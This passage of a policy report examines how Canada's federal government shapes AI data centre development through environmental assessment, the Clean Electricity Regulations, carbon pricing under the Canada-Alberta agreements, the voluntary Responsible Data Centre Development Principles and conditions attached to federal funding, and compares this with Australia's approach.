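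The federal agency's argument that other laws cover the effects is fairly convincing for fish, birds and historic sites. Those laws apply with or without an impact assessment, and a company that destroys fish habitat without federal permission breaks the law. Provincial regulators can also reject a plant. Alberta waived the environmental assessment for the 1.4 GW gas plant at Olds, but its utilities commission still refused to approve the plant.

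The argument is much weaker on climate change. None of the laws the agency named for Greenlight limits carbon dioxide. Permits also cover one project at a time, although much of the concern is about the total across projects. A federal document put planned data centre projects at up to 20 GW, according to The Canadian Press' *Data centre capacity could soar to 20 GW in planned projects* (2026). A quarter of that capacity, running constantly on gas, would emit about 17 million tonnes a year at Wang's rate for an efficient plant.

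The Government of Canada (2026) also promised that gas plants would still go through "equally robust" provincial and federal assessment processes. That promise is hard to reconcile with the fact that Alberta waived environmental assessments for Mihta Askiy, Olds and Wonder Valley. A permit application may contain good technical work, but an assessment gathers the effects into one public document and lets people comment on the whole project.

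The agency's record doesn't settle the matter either. If it never ordered a full assessment of a gas plant, the reviews may have been a waste of time, as Ottawa concluded. But the law told the agency to disregard the effect that gas plants always cause, so it may have been looking only at effects they seldom cause. In that case, better reviews would have required changing the Act, and a court decision in October 2026 made such a change harder.

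### The October ruling

On 9 October 2026 the Alberta Court of Appeal found, four to one, that the amended Impact Assessment Act was still unconstitutional. The majority objected that Ottawa could stop a provincial project that had even the smallest effect on a federal subject (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Alberta Court of Appeal says Ottawa’s Impact Assessment Act is still unconstitutional*). The majority also objected that federal officials could attach conditions to the whole project rather than only to its federal effects.

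The ruling came in a reference, so it is formally an opinion, but governments almost always follow such opinions. On 12 November Ottawa said it would amend the Act rather than appeal to the Supreme Court (Murray, *Feds won't appeal Alberta court ruling that Impact Assessment Act is unconstitutional*, 2026). Climate lawyers were disappointed or "flabbergasted" (The Canadian Press, *Feds Won't Appeal Alberta Court Ruling That Impact Assessment Act Is Unconstitutional*, 2026). *Environmental Federalism at a Crossroads* (Chalifour and Wright, 2026) argues that Ottawa had accepted a narrow view of its own power that would limit climate action for generations.

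Alberta's justice minister, Mickey Amery, said the amendments would end "all federal interference in intra-provincial infrastructure projects", according to the Government of Alberta's *‘No new pipelines’ law defeated* (2026). His claim goes further than the court's ruling. The judges accepted that Parliament may be able to create an assessment scheme that complements existing environmental regulation, and their ruling did not affect federal laws on fisheries or migratory birds.

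The ruling has little immediate effect on data centres, because Ottawa had removed gas plants from the list five weeks earlier. It matters more for what Ottawa could do next. The environment minister can order a review of a project that is not on the list, which would be the obvious way to examine Wonder Valley, but doing so now would mean relying on an Act that Ottawa has agreed to rewrite.

### The Clean Electricity Regulations

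The second federal measure is the Clean Electricity Regulations, which Ottawa published in December 2024. They limit how much carbon dioxide may be emitted in a year by each fossil-fuelled generating unit of 25 MW or more that is connected to the grid. The limits begin in 2035, with later dates for some plants that were already running.

The limit is based on a unit's size, at 65 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each gigawatt-hour the unit would produce if it ran at full power all year. A 650 MW plant would produce 5,694 gigawatt-hours, so its limit would be about 370,000 tonnes. If it ran constantly, it would emit about 2.2 million tonnes at the rate Wang estimated for an efficient gas plant, about 383 tonnes per gigawatt-hour. To stay within the limit, the owner could run the plant about 17% of the time or capture most of its carbon dioxide. Offset credits would let the plant emit a little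 more.

These rules would be strict for a data centre that needs power day and night. Wonder Valley's first phase would emit 1.3 million tonnes even with Wang's 80% capture, but the limit for a grid-connected 1,400 MW plant would be about 800,000 tonnes.

However, a plant with no connection to the grid is exempt. The exemption comes from the scope of the regulations, although The Deep Dive attributes it to the agreement between Ottawa and Alberta. Ottawa wrote the regulations to clean up the power that utilities and other generators supply to the public. When it drafted them, few off-grid plants were large enough to matter much nationally. Wonder Valley would be larger than any power station in Canada, and the limits would never apply to it if it stayed off the grid.

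The exemption could also affect how developers design their projects. Alberta's tethered data centres depend on plants that sell into the common market, so the federal limits would cover those plants. A developer could avoid the limits by cutting the plant off from the grid, but the data centre could not draw on the grid when a turbine failed, and other customers could not use the plant's spare power. Alberta's developers do not have to make this choice for now, because Ottawa has suspended the regulations there.

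### The Canada-Alberta memorandum

Ottawa agreed to the suspension in the memorandum of understanding that Prime Minister Mark Carney and Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, signed on 27 November 2025. Most of the memorandum concerns an oil pipeline to the Pacific, carbon capture and carbon pricing. The two governments also agreed to expand Alberta's power supply, partly so that the province could host large AI data centres. According to BLG, they linked this to the federal plan for computing power under Canadian control. The governments also envisaged stronger power links with British Columbia and Saskatchewan. McLennan Ross' *Federal-Provincial Cooperation in the Canada-Alberta Electricity MOU* says these links would give Alberta access to cleaner electricity.

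Ottawa suspended the Clean Electricity Regulations in Alberta until the two governments reached a new carbon pricing agreement, which they planned to do by 1 April 2026, according to CanREA's *Alberta-federal MOU* (2025). The regulations' limits don't start until 2035, but the suspension matters to developers now because Mihta Askiy's owners expect their plant to operate for 30 years and Greenlight's expect at least 40. A bank financing such a plant has to consider whether the plant could still run constantly after its first few years.

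Alberta and Canada missed their deadline for carbon pricing (Torys, 2026) but reached an agreement on impact assessment on time. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada announced it on 2 April in *Alberta and Canada sign co-operation agreement to accelerate major project assessments* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Co-operation Agreement on Environmental and Impact Assessment* is meant to put each project through a single assessment that respects both governments' jurisdiction.

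On 15 May they signed a longer Implementation Agreement, which replaced the open-ended suspension with a plan that depends on the courts. Alberta had asked its Court of Appeal, in a case separate from the one about impact assessment, whether the Clean Electricity Regulations were constitutional. Under the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, Ottawa will keep the regulations on hold in Alberta until that case and any appeal to the Supreme Court are over. Ottawa would have to repeal the regulations if they were struck down, but if they were upheld, the two governments would have to negotiate an "equivalency agreement", which under federal environmental law lets provincial measures replace federal ones.

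Whether Ottawa wins or loses in court, the governments intend that the federal limits will not apply in Alberta. A federal win would preserve the regulations in other provinces and let Ottawa bargain harder over the Alberta measures that replace the federal limits. If Ottawa loses, the regulations would be repealed across the country, including in provinces that never challenged them.

The Implementation Agreement also commits both governments to work towards doubling Alberta's grid by 2050, with more gas-fired generation as well as lower-carbon power. A joint working group will look for ways to bring the electricity sector's emissions to net zero by the same year. The agreement explicitly recognises Alberta's authority over its electricity generation sites and facilities. Its only provision on data centres is for the two governments to work together to finish Alberta's policy framework by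 1 July 2026. Alberta issued its Data Centre Regulation three weeks before the deadline.

Ottawa has thus influenced Alberta's data centre policy by agreement rather than by federal law. It gave up a limit on emissions in return for a commitment on carbon pricing. The value of that exchange depends on how much a gas plant would pay under the carbon price.

### What the carbon price would cost

Alberta runs its own carbon pricing system, TIER, for large industrial emitters. The federal Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act sets a minimum standard, and Ottawa can impose its own system on a province that falls short. The federal price for 2026 is $110 a tonne. Alberta froze its price at $95 in May 2025, but Ottawa negotiated instead of imposing its own system.

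Under the Implementation Agreement, Alberta's carbon price stays at $95 for 2026, then rises to $100 in 2027, $115 in 2030 and $140 in 2040. The previous federal schedule would have reached $170 in 2030. Ottawa agreed to align its national minimum with the new prices, so the deal with Alberta is lowering the standard for every province. Blakes' *Implementation Of The Canada-Alberta MOU* (2026) expected the federal amendments by the end of 2026.

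A power plant pays these prices only on emissions above a benchmark, which TIER sets for electricity at about 0.34 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in 2026. The owner can pay the full price into a provincial fund or buy credits from companies that emitted less than their own benchmarks. Credits are much cheaper. They were trading at $40 a tonne in May, according to the Prime Minister of Canada (2026), and Blakes reported prices as low as $20.

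The calculation for Wonder Valley's first phase, using 2026 prices and Wang's estimate of its emissions, goes as follows:

- **Electricity produced:** 1,400 MW × 8,760 hours = 12.26 million megawatt-hours
- **Emissions:** 4.7 million tonnes
- **Emissions allowed free of charge:** 12.26 million × 0.34 = 4.17 million tonnes
- **Emissions it pays for:** 4.7 million − 4.17 million = 0.53 million tonnes
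- **Cost at $95 a tonne:** about $50 million a year

That is about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, far less than the 13 cents Hydro-Québec wants to charge data centres. The result depends heavily on the emissions estimate, because the plant pays only for the small difference between two large numbers. If the plant emitted 5% less than Wang expects, its cost would fall to about $28 million.

The price has more effect on the choice of turbine. Mihta Askiy's developers plan to start with simple-cycle turbines, which waste more heat, and later convert them to combined cycle. The table assumes that a simple-cycle plant emits 0.55 tonnes per megawatt-hour and that every plant runs at full power all year.

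| Plant | Emissions (million tonnes) | Above the benchmark (million tonnes) | Yearly cost at $95 | Yearly cost with $40 credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 MW, combined cycle | 4.70 | 0.53 | $50 million | $21 million |
| 650 MW, combined cycle | 2.18 | 0.25 | $23 million | $10 million |
| 650 MW, simple cycle | 3.13 | 1.20 | $114 million | $48 million |

Converting the 650 MW plant would save about $90 million a year at the full price and $38 million with $40 credits, not counting savings on gas. That gives the owners a good reason to convert early, though the higher cost of combined-cycle equipment offsets some of the savings.

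The price of credits matters even more for carbon capture. If capture cut the first phase's emissions from 4.7 to 1.3 million tonnes, the plant would fall well below its benchmark and could sell credits. The 3.4-million-tonne reduction would be worth $323 million a year at $95 a tonne, but $136 million at $40 and $68 million at $20. A company deciding whether to pay for capture equipment and a pipeline would look at the price it could get for its credits.

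The governments acknowledged this problem and agreed on ways to raise the price of credits. Alberta is to set a minimum price of $60 from 2030, rising to $110 in 2040. It planned to enact this minimum by the end of 2026. Ottawa and Alberta will also jointly guarantee the carbon price for projects that cut up to 75 million tonnes of emissions in total, with each government paying up to $600 million. A government that abandons its carbon pricing commitments becomes responsible for the whole guarantee.

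These measures should make capture more attractive in the 2030s. But the agreement slows the tightening of the electricity benchmark from 2% a year to 1%. At the full price, this would reduce what Wonder Valley's first phase owes in 2030 from about $150 million to about $81 million.

The memorandum mentioned a carbon price of at least $130, which CanREA understood to apply by 2030. The final agreement sets a target for credits to reach $130 in 2040. Ottawa therefore immediately suspended its emissions limits in return for a carbon price that will rise slowly and for now costs an efficient gas plant very little.

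### Regulating tonnes but not megawatts

None of these federal measures sets the amount of electricity a data centre may use. The carbon price applies to each tonne emitted above the benchmark, whether the power goes to an AI company or a steel mill. The Clean Electricity Regulations limit how much carbon dioxide a plant emits. If a 650 MW plant in another province reached its annual limit, the data centre it served could keep running on as much grid power as the province allowed.

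Regulating emissions is harder to separate from regulating electricity when a data centre is off the grid. The data centre has no other source of power, so a strict limit on its plant's emissions would also limit its electricity unless the owner added carbon capture or switched fuels. Alberta could argue that such a limit really regulated electricity. Ottawa could reply that the effect on electricity was secondary to reducing pollution, and that the owner could use as much clean power as it liked. The current regulations avoid the question by exempting off-grid plants.

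Federal environmental rules could still determine whether a gas-powered data centre made financial sense. A strict carbon limit or a refused fisheries permit could stop a project that the province had approved. Ottawa has no direct authority over a data centre's electricity, but it shares responsibility for regulating the pollution from generating it. It has chosen to use less of that authority in Alberta, where developers are planning most of the gas plants.

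## Federal funding and voluntary principles

The federal government can influence data centres without regulating them, by asking companies for public promises and by funding projects on its own terms. In September 2026 it secured promises from many of the industry's biggest companies, including one about electricity costs. Its funding for large data centres has moved more slowly, although its AI strategy calls for more of these centres.

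### The five principles

Solomon announced Canada's Responsible Data Centre Development Principles in Markham, Ontario, on 3 September 2026, together with Tim Tierney, president of the Federation of Canadian Municipalities. The full text is in ISED's *Canada's Responsible Data Centre Development Principles* (2026). ISED is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department. Under the principles, data centres must:

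1. create lasting benefits for the places that host them, such as jobs, training, tax revenue or access to computing power
2. not shift electricity costs to Canadians
3. minimise their water use and environmental impacts
4. be open about their local impacts, including power use, noise and emissions
5. bring strategic value to Canada, such as investment, research and greater digital security

The word "must" appears 18 times in the text, but the principles have no legal force.

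The first 23 signatories, listed in ISED's *Government of Canada launches Canada’s Responsible Data Centre Development Principles* (2026), include Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Bell, QScale, the Canadian AI company Cohere, and Sovereign Digital Infrastructure, the minority owner of the Mihta Askiy project in northern Alberta. The list includes none of Kevin O'Leary's companies, though his Wonder Valley plan calls for more power than any other project described so far.

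Another 19 companies had joined by 22 September, bringing the total to 42, according to ISED's *Government of Canada welcomes 19 additional signatories* (2026). They include Nvidia, IBM, Lenovo and the data centre developer Vantage, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia, IBM, Lenovo, Vantage sign up to Canadian responsible data centres pact*. Nvidia and Lenovo mainly sell equipment to data centres, so their support does little to protect ratepayers. Support from the developers and operators who sign connection agreements matters more.

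### What the electricity promise covers

The second principle affects power bills most directly. Households and businesses already on the grid must not pay "project-driven electricity system costs". Developers must pay to connect and serve their projects, including any new generation, transmission lines, substations and grid upgrades. They pay only for what is "directly attributable" to their development, in proportion to its scale and impact. Projects must also not make the grid less reliable and, "where required", must contribute new supply, infrastructure, storage or flexible demand.

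CircleID's *Canada Sets National Principles for Responsible Data-Centre Development* calls these provisions "unusually specific for a national statement of principles". They are, but their most important phrase is undefined. Attribution is clear for a substation that serves one data centre, but harder for a wind farm that supplies a whole province.

Google announced its support for the principles on the day they were launched, in *Supporting Canada's Responsible Data Centre Development Principles* (2026). Yet it opposes Hydro-Québec's proposed 13-cent rate, arguing that new wind farms and dams serve everyone. If that argument is right, Google can keep its promise while paying the existing rate. Hydro-Québec could use the same principle to defend the higher rate, which would cost a 100 MW data centre almost $50 million more a year.

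In Alberta's competitive market, a large new load can raise the price of power. A higher market price is not obviously a "system cost", so a company could keep its promise while other customers' bills went up.

The rest of the text adds few firm obligations on electricity. Blakes takes "where required" to mean where a province requires it, so developers would have to bring their own power only if provincial rules already required it. The wording on the source of that power is softer, as priority "should" go to low-emission energy. Sovereign Digital Infrastructure could therefore sign while planning a 650 MW gas plant.

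The fourth principle may be the most useful to a regulator or town council. Developers must provide independently verifiable information about the power they expect to use, then report on their main commitments over time. But they may withhold confidential commercial information, and CircleID found no reporting timetable or common numerical thresholds. The principle also covers only a project's local impacts, so a company that has asked three provinces to supply the same data centre would not have to tell any of them about the other two.

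### Who would enforce the promises

When a reporter asked whether Ottawa would hold the signatories to account, Solomon said the federal government had meant only to develop a basic framework. He said provincial regulators could write rules with "more legislative teeth". According to BetaKit's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and others sign Canada’s new data centre framework*, he stressed that the principles did not create a new federal review and called them a "tool" for local authorities. The framework has no binding definitions and no penalties for companies that ignore it.

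Solomon also said that most of the issues in the principles fall under provincial or municipal jurisdiction, Hemmadi reported. Those governments would enforce the commitments through their own approvals or agreements with data centre operators. The federal government would make sure provinces and municipalities had reliable data. ISED took the same view in its launch release, calling decisions about data centre development "fundamentally local".

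A province could make the second principle binding quite easily. Its utility could write the full cost of upgrades into a connection agreement, and its regulator could set a rate that recovers the cost of new supply. A municipality with planning powers could make annual reports on power use a condition of its approval. In each case provincial law would require the company to comply, but having signed the principles, the company would find it harder to argue that the demand was unreasonable. Blakes expects developers to take guidance from the principles because much of the industry has endorsed them, and thinks provinces without their own data centre rules may borrow from them.

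Limits on federal jurisdiction only partly explain why the federal text is so weak. Ottawa probably could not fine a company for paying too little for provincial power. But even without authority over the grid, it could have asked signatories to accept an independent audit, published a yearly comparison of their results, or limited federal funding to companies that kept their promises.

The Competition Act, an existing federal law, might also apply. It prohibits companies from making materially misleading claims to the public to promote their business. A company that advertised its commitment to ratepayers while knowingly passing its costs on to them might face a complaint. The case would be difficult because people could honestly disagree widely about what "directly attributable" means.

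### The reception

The lack of enforcement drew the most criticism. Dru Jay, executive director of the advocacy group Council of Canadians, said that if companies broke their commitments "there'll be no consequences at all from the federal government", and accused Ottawa of shifting responsibility to others. Solomon replied that the promises had value even without legal force, because "industry leaders have recognized that community standards are high" (Serapio, 2026, *Why federal guidelines for AI data centres are facing pushback*).

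Critics also objected to how Ottawa wrote the principles. *No Public Input on Ottawa’s Public Input Principles for Data Centre Development* (MacPherson, 2026) reported that Ottawa drafted them behind closed doors, without directly consulting the public. Hemmadi described several months of talks with industry, Indigenous groups, the Federation of Canadian Municipalities and all levels of government. Both accounts can be true, because Ottawa could consult organisations without asking the public. The omission is still awkward, since the principles tell developers to involve communities early.

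Stephen Legault of Environmental Defence called the principles a starting point but wanted regulation to close the loopholes. In *Statement from Stephen Legault*, he warned that 30 proposed data centres in Alberta could double the province's electricity demand and add at least 24 million tonnes of emissions a year. Jason Wang estimated roughly the same emissions for Wonder Valley alone at full size. Both estimates are for projects that may never open, and they must rest on different assumptions about how much developers will build or how often the plants will run.

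Legault's complaint about emissions is stronger than Jay's about enforcement in general. Ottawa can reasonably answer that provinces have the authority to act on electricity costs, but it has its own authority over carbon dioxide. It also announced these voluntary principles on the same day that it stopped automatic federal reviews of gas plants.

The Pembina Institute was more supportive. In *Federal data centre framework sets right direction* (2026), it welcomed the framework but described the provinces as key to its success. Two weeks later, the institute published a report on how to turn the principles into practical requirements. In *Canada has responsible data centre principles*, the institute recommends enforceable commitments, clear reporting and low-emission electricity. It also wants provinces to reduce the need for new utility infrastructure wherever possible, which would limit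 the costs to be allocated.

The institute advises governments to specify the results they want rather than the technologies, because electricity systems differ so much between provinces. It also advises them to assess each project against all five principles together. This could produce difficult trade-offs, since a gas-powered data centre might protect ratepayers by supplying its own electricity but have high emissions, while one that used Quebec's hydroelectricity might have low emissions but protect ratepayers less.

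### What Canadians think of data centres

Ottawa wrote the principles partly to win public trust. In an Angus Reid Institute survey released on 1 June 2026, 68% of about 1,800 Canadians said they would oppose a large AI data centre near their home. Most respondents cited energy and environmental sustainability and the effects on their neighbourhood and surrounding communities. However, 46% agreed that Canada needs domestic AI infrastructure such as data centres to keep control over the technology, according to Global News.

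These answers do not conflict, because many people would accept an airport or a landfill in their province but not next door. The question about homes measures both that reluctance and any particular dislike of AI. The result is good evidence that developers will meet local opposition, but weaker evidence that Canadians want the federal government to stop or slow construction. The survey came out three months before the principles, so it cannot show whether the principles changed anyone's mind.

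Local opposition has already affected municipal policy and company hiring. Municipalities from Mississauga, Ontario, to Rocky View County, Alberta, have paused new data centres, Hemmadi reported. Opposition can therefore delay a project even after its developer has found enough power. Anthropic has advertised for managers to coordinate charitable giving and community investment in places where it hopes to operate, according to BetaKit.

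### How Ottawa encourages demand

The *AI for All* strategy, which Solomon and Prime Minister Mark Carney released in June 2026, proposes building "large-scale" data centres and expanding AI use across industry, government and the public. The strategy's plans would require Canada to double its electricity grid capacity by 2050. Global News reported that Melissa Lantsman, the Conservatives' deputy leader, called the strategy "a very ambitious plan which lacks a lot of details".

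That would mean growth of about 2.9% a year for 24 years. Data centres would account for only part of it, because electric cars, heat pumps and factories also need more power. Even if developers built all 20 GW of data centres in the federal count of planned projects and ran them constantly, the centres would use about 175 terawatt-hours a year, a little under 30% of what Canada generates now. Ottawa can fairly describe the expansion as more than a service to AI companies, but data centres could use a large share of the added power.

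Ottawa is also trying to increase supply. It has an electricity strategy, *Powering Canada Strong*, and its November 2026 budget included C$52 billion for electrification. Spending on electrification can add capacity for data centres, but it can also increase competition for power, since electric cars and furnaces add to demand. Provinces would still have to decide which customers got any extra capacity.

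The clearest example of federal promotion is Ottawa's call, open from 15 January to 15 February 2026, for companies to propose "sovereign", or Canadian-controlled, AI data centres. Each had to have a planned capacity of more than 100 MW, according to ISED's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres*. A minimum size is unusual in energy policy, where provinces generally scrutinise larger projects more closely. Every eligible project would exceed the thresholds of 75 MW in Alberta and 5 MW in Quebec, and the 50 MW that Ontario has suggested.

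The minimum makes sense for AI policy because training a very advanced model can require thousands of chips in one place, and several small data centres might not be able to do the same work. But it also means Ottawa asked for the kind of load that is hardest for provincial grids to absorb.

Federal programs also support demand less visibly. On 12 May 2026 Solomon announced $66 million for 44 projects from the AI Compute Access Fund, which helps Canadian companies pay for computing power, according to Government of Canada (2026). The fund totals $300 million. If a tenth of the $66 million paid for electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would buy 66 million kilowatt-hours, or an average of 7.5 MW for a year. This is a rough illustration, since the share spent on power varies, but it suggests the fund affects the grid much less than one large data centre would.

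Direct support for construction could have a greater effect. Hemmadi reported that the federal government is supporting a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, with $240 million, and that Cohere is the main tenant and the American company CoreWeave operates it.

### What the spending power allows

Parliament can spend money on subjects it cannot regulate. Lawyers call this the federal spending power. The constitution does not name it, but courts have inferred it from Parliament's authority to raise taxes and manage federal property. Health care is the best-known example. Provinces run their own hospital and medical insurance, but if a province allows doctors to charge patients extra for insured services, its federal funding is reduced by the amount of those charges under the Canada Health Act.

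Offering money on certain terms is legally different from ordering someone to do something. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that Ottawa did not regulate a provincial subject merely by withholding money it had previously provided for that subject. However, the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, had set a limit in 1937, when it struck down a federal unemployment insurance scheme and held that Parliament could not use a spending law to take over a provincial subject.

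This gives Ottawa considerable freedom in dealing with data centres. A contract that reduced a company's subsidy if its data centre used grid power on the coldest evenings would probably be valid, because the company could have refused the money, whereas a federal law that fined every data centre for doing so would probably be invalid. The table shows how similar hypothetical conditions could work with different kinds of federal support.

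| Federal support | Possible condition on electricity | Response if the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Pay the full cost of grid upgrades | Stop the payments or demand repayment |
| Loan | Use less power when the grid is strained | Raise the interest rate or call in the loan |
| Tax credit | Use power from plants that meet an emissions limit | Refuse the credit or recover it |
| Computing contract | Publish electricity use every month | Withhold payment or buy from another company |

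Computing contracts may be the simplest of these, because the federal government needs computing power for its own departments and can choose suppliers like any other customer. According to Hemmadi, it has promised to use its funding programs and its own purchases to encourage Canadian-controlled data centres, and to set strong requirements for projects it supports.

The value of the support limits what Ottawa can ask in return. Suppose it lends $400 million to a 120 MW data centre at two percentage points below a bank's interest rate, saving the company $8 million a year. In exchange, Ottawa asks the company to cut its demand by 30 MW for the 100 hours when the grid is most strained, a total of 3,000 megawatt-hours. The company should accept if each lost megawatt-hour of computing costs it less than about $2,667. Otherwise, it will refuse the loan or ask for a bigger one. A very rich company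 may not need the loan, so these conditions would have the least effect on some of the largest data centres.

Provinces can sometimes prevent such agreements. Since April 2025, Alberta has required its municipalities, universities and other provincial bodies to get provincial approval before making agreements with Ottawa. Quebec has had a similar rule for much longer. These laws do not stop an ordinary private company from accepting a federal loan, though the company would still need a province to connect it to the grid.

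Ottawa can also set conditions for the provinces. In its 2024 budget, it planned a 15% tax credit for investment in clean electricity. Provincially owned utilities would qualify only if their province committed to work towards a net-zero grid by 2035 and to pass the savings on to ratepayers. Ottawa would have influenced the electricity supply and household bills without ordering any utility to act.

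### The conditions Ottawa has set so far

Ottawa has used little of this freedom with large data centres. In the 2026 call, it asked applicants to explain how they would manage their energy use and limit noise and environmental harm. It would evaluate subjects including "energy and utilities", Indigenous participation, Canadian control, readiness to build and sources of finance, according to Torys (2026). ISED also gave preference to projects that minimised environmental impacts and had a clear path to completion, which a project could hardly have without a realistic source of power.

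These criteria are for choosing between applicants and do not impose duties after a data centre opens. A company could score well by promising flexible demand and later fail to provide it. The federal government could enforce that promise only if it were in a binding contract.

According to ISED, applicants were competing for a possible non-binding memorandum of understanding, under which they and the government would explore ways to make the data centre possible. The department could also refer projects that did not fit the call to other federal funders, such as the Canada Infrastructure Bank, which lends to infrastructure projects. Conditions on electricity could therefore come from a different institution under a later agreement.

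By September, only the telecommunications company Telus had received federal backing under the call, and the two sides had not announced a final deal. As of May, the government had not committed or distributed any funding, according to ISED's *Government of Canada and TELUS advance work to build sovereign AI infrastructure* (2026). The final agreement would be a good test of how seriously the government takes its own principles. It could, for example, make the second principle a contractual duty to pay for specific grid upgrades.

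### Does paying for data centres make Ottawa responsible?

The case against Solomon's position is stronger when the federal government subsidizes a data centre, because the government cannot easily claim full credit for the investment and no responsibility for the electricity it uses. Ottawa supports a project because it believes the project would otherwise be smaller, later or impossible. If it is right, its support also causes some of the extra electricity demand. If the company would have built the same data centre anyway, Ottawa has added little to demand but has largely wasted the subsidy.

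The costs and benefits can also fall on different governments. A federal minister can announce new computing capacity for the whole country, while one province has to find the power and its ratepayers bear the risk if the project fails. Ottawa therefore has less reason than the province to ask whether a smaller data centre, or one elsewhere, would be almost as useful.

Federal support does not entitle anyone to electricity. In Ontario, a data centre covered by the new rules would need the provincial energy minister's approval to connect to the grid, according to the Environmental Registry of Ontario's *New Requirements for Data Centres Seeking to Connect to the Electricity Grid*. Federal support does not exempt a project from this requirement.

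British Columbia's limits are even stricter. No project can have more than 145 MW of the 400 MW on offer there, according to BLG (2026). A data centre proposed under the federal call would therefore have to be between 100 and 145 MW if it relied entirely on this grid power. The 300 MW reserved for AI could supply at most two projects of that size. The federal government could fund a third, but it could not make BC Hydro connect that project in the same round.

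The reply is convincing about who controls the grid but less so about whether provinces decide freely, because refusing a federally funded project could lose the province investment and annoy a government it needs for other things. Ontario's draft Playbook also counts fit with federal planning in a project's favour. Provinces can bargain too, by asking for federal help with power plants in return for hosting data centres. BLG describes Alberta as the most openly welcoming of the four largest provinces, partly because its agreement with Ottawa encourages more electricity for Canadian data centres.

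Each government should be responsible for what it can decide. A province should answer for connecting more data centres than its grid can support, or for charging them too little for electricity. Ottawa should answer for which projects it funds and on what terms. Even though the provinces control electricity, Ottawa should ask a company how it will limit its effect on the grid before giving it public money.

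### How Australia compares

Australia, also a large federation trying to attract data centres, began with a similar approach. On 23 March 2026 its national government published five expectations for developers of large data centres. They created no new legal obligations, but the government said it would prioritize proposals that closely matched them and simplify its dealings with those developers, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. This gives developers in Australia a practical reason to comply, which Canada's principles do not offer.

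Another law firm, MinterEllison, expects the policy to affect approvals and dealings with government. Its *Regulating the data centre boom* advises investors to check early whether a project meets the expectations. New South Wales, the most populous state, also consulted in March on data centre rules that follow the national expectations. Canada could copy the promise of faster federal service without new constitutional powers, though the incentive would be weaker now that gas-powered data centres rarely need a federal review.

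In July 2026 the Australian government went further by planning to make large data centres pay for their grid connections. Such a plan becomes binding only through legislation or a change to the electricity market's rules, and Australia has two advantages over Canada in making such a change.

The first difference is that Australia's constitution gives its national parliament a specific power to make laws about trading, financial and foreign corporations. In 2006 the High Court interpreted this power broadly enough to uphold a national system of workplace law that the states had opposed. A law about how large companies pay for electricity connections might rely on the same power. Canada's Parliament has no equivalent. It can create companies, but it cannot regulate a local business simply because a corporation owns it.

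Australia's second advantage is that its eastern and southern states cooperate in a shared electricity market with one operator and one set of rules. Western Australia runs a separate system. South Australia passed the main law in 1996, and the other participating states apply it as their own. A national commission can change the rules for all of them at once. The arrangement also suits the physical grid, because a new data centre in one of these states can affect supply and prices in the others.

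Canadian provinces could build something similar. In 2018 the Supreme Court approved a plan for a cooperative national regulator of financial markets, under which willing provinces would have adopted the same law. The governments involved abandoned the plan in 2021 after years of disagreement. A shared electricity regulator would probably be harder to negotiate, because Quebec would be sharing rules for its cheap hydroelectricity with provinces that have little hydroelectricity, and the provinces would gain less because their grids are poorly connected.
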